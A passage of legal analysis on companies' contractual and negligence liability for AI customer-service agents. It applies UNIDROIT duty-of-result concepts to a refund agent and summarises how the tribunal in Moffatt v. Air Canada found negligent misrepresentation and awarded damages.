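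The UNIDROIT rules do not cover consumer transactions, so they apply to the refund agent only by analogy. Filing a claim is more like delivering steel than launching a satellite, and "I'll file it today" is worded as a promise of a result. Getting the claim accepted would more naturally call for best efforts, because it is riskier and partly depends on the customer's evidence. A company probably could not weaken its duty by pointing to its model's error rate, because the relevant risk is the one normally involved in filing claims, not the one the company added by choosing to use a language model.

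The refund limit protects the company's own money, so the company doesn't owe it to customers. The limit could become a duty of result if the agent's supplier guaranteed in its contract with the company that no larger refund would go out without approval. A supplier with a sound gate could accept that term much more safely than one that relied on training.

Unless someone expressly promises a result, the law often requires only that they take care. According to OHADAC, a project to harmonize business law in the Caribbean, English law generally requires service providers to use reasonable care and skill, while sellers must supply goods of satisfactory quality.

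Liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also depended on whether the airline had taken enough care. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

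A company's record can matter under this standard, because an operator that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could offer the results as evidence of reasonable care. Air Canada offered no such evidence and did not explain what sort of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model. It did point out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

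The tribunal based the damages on the one answer Moffatt received. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, so the airline owed the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees. The decision did not consider how often the chatbot had answered other passengers correctly.
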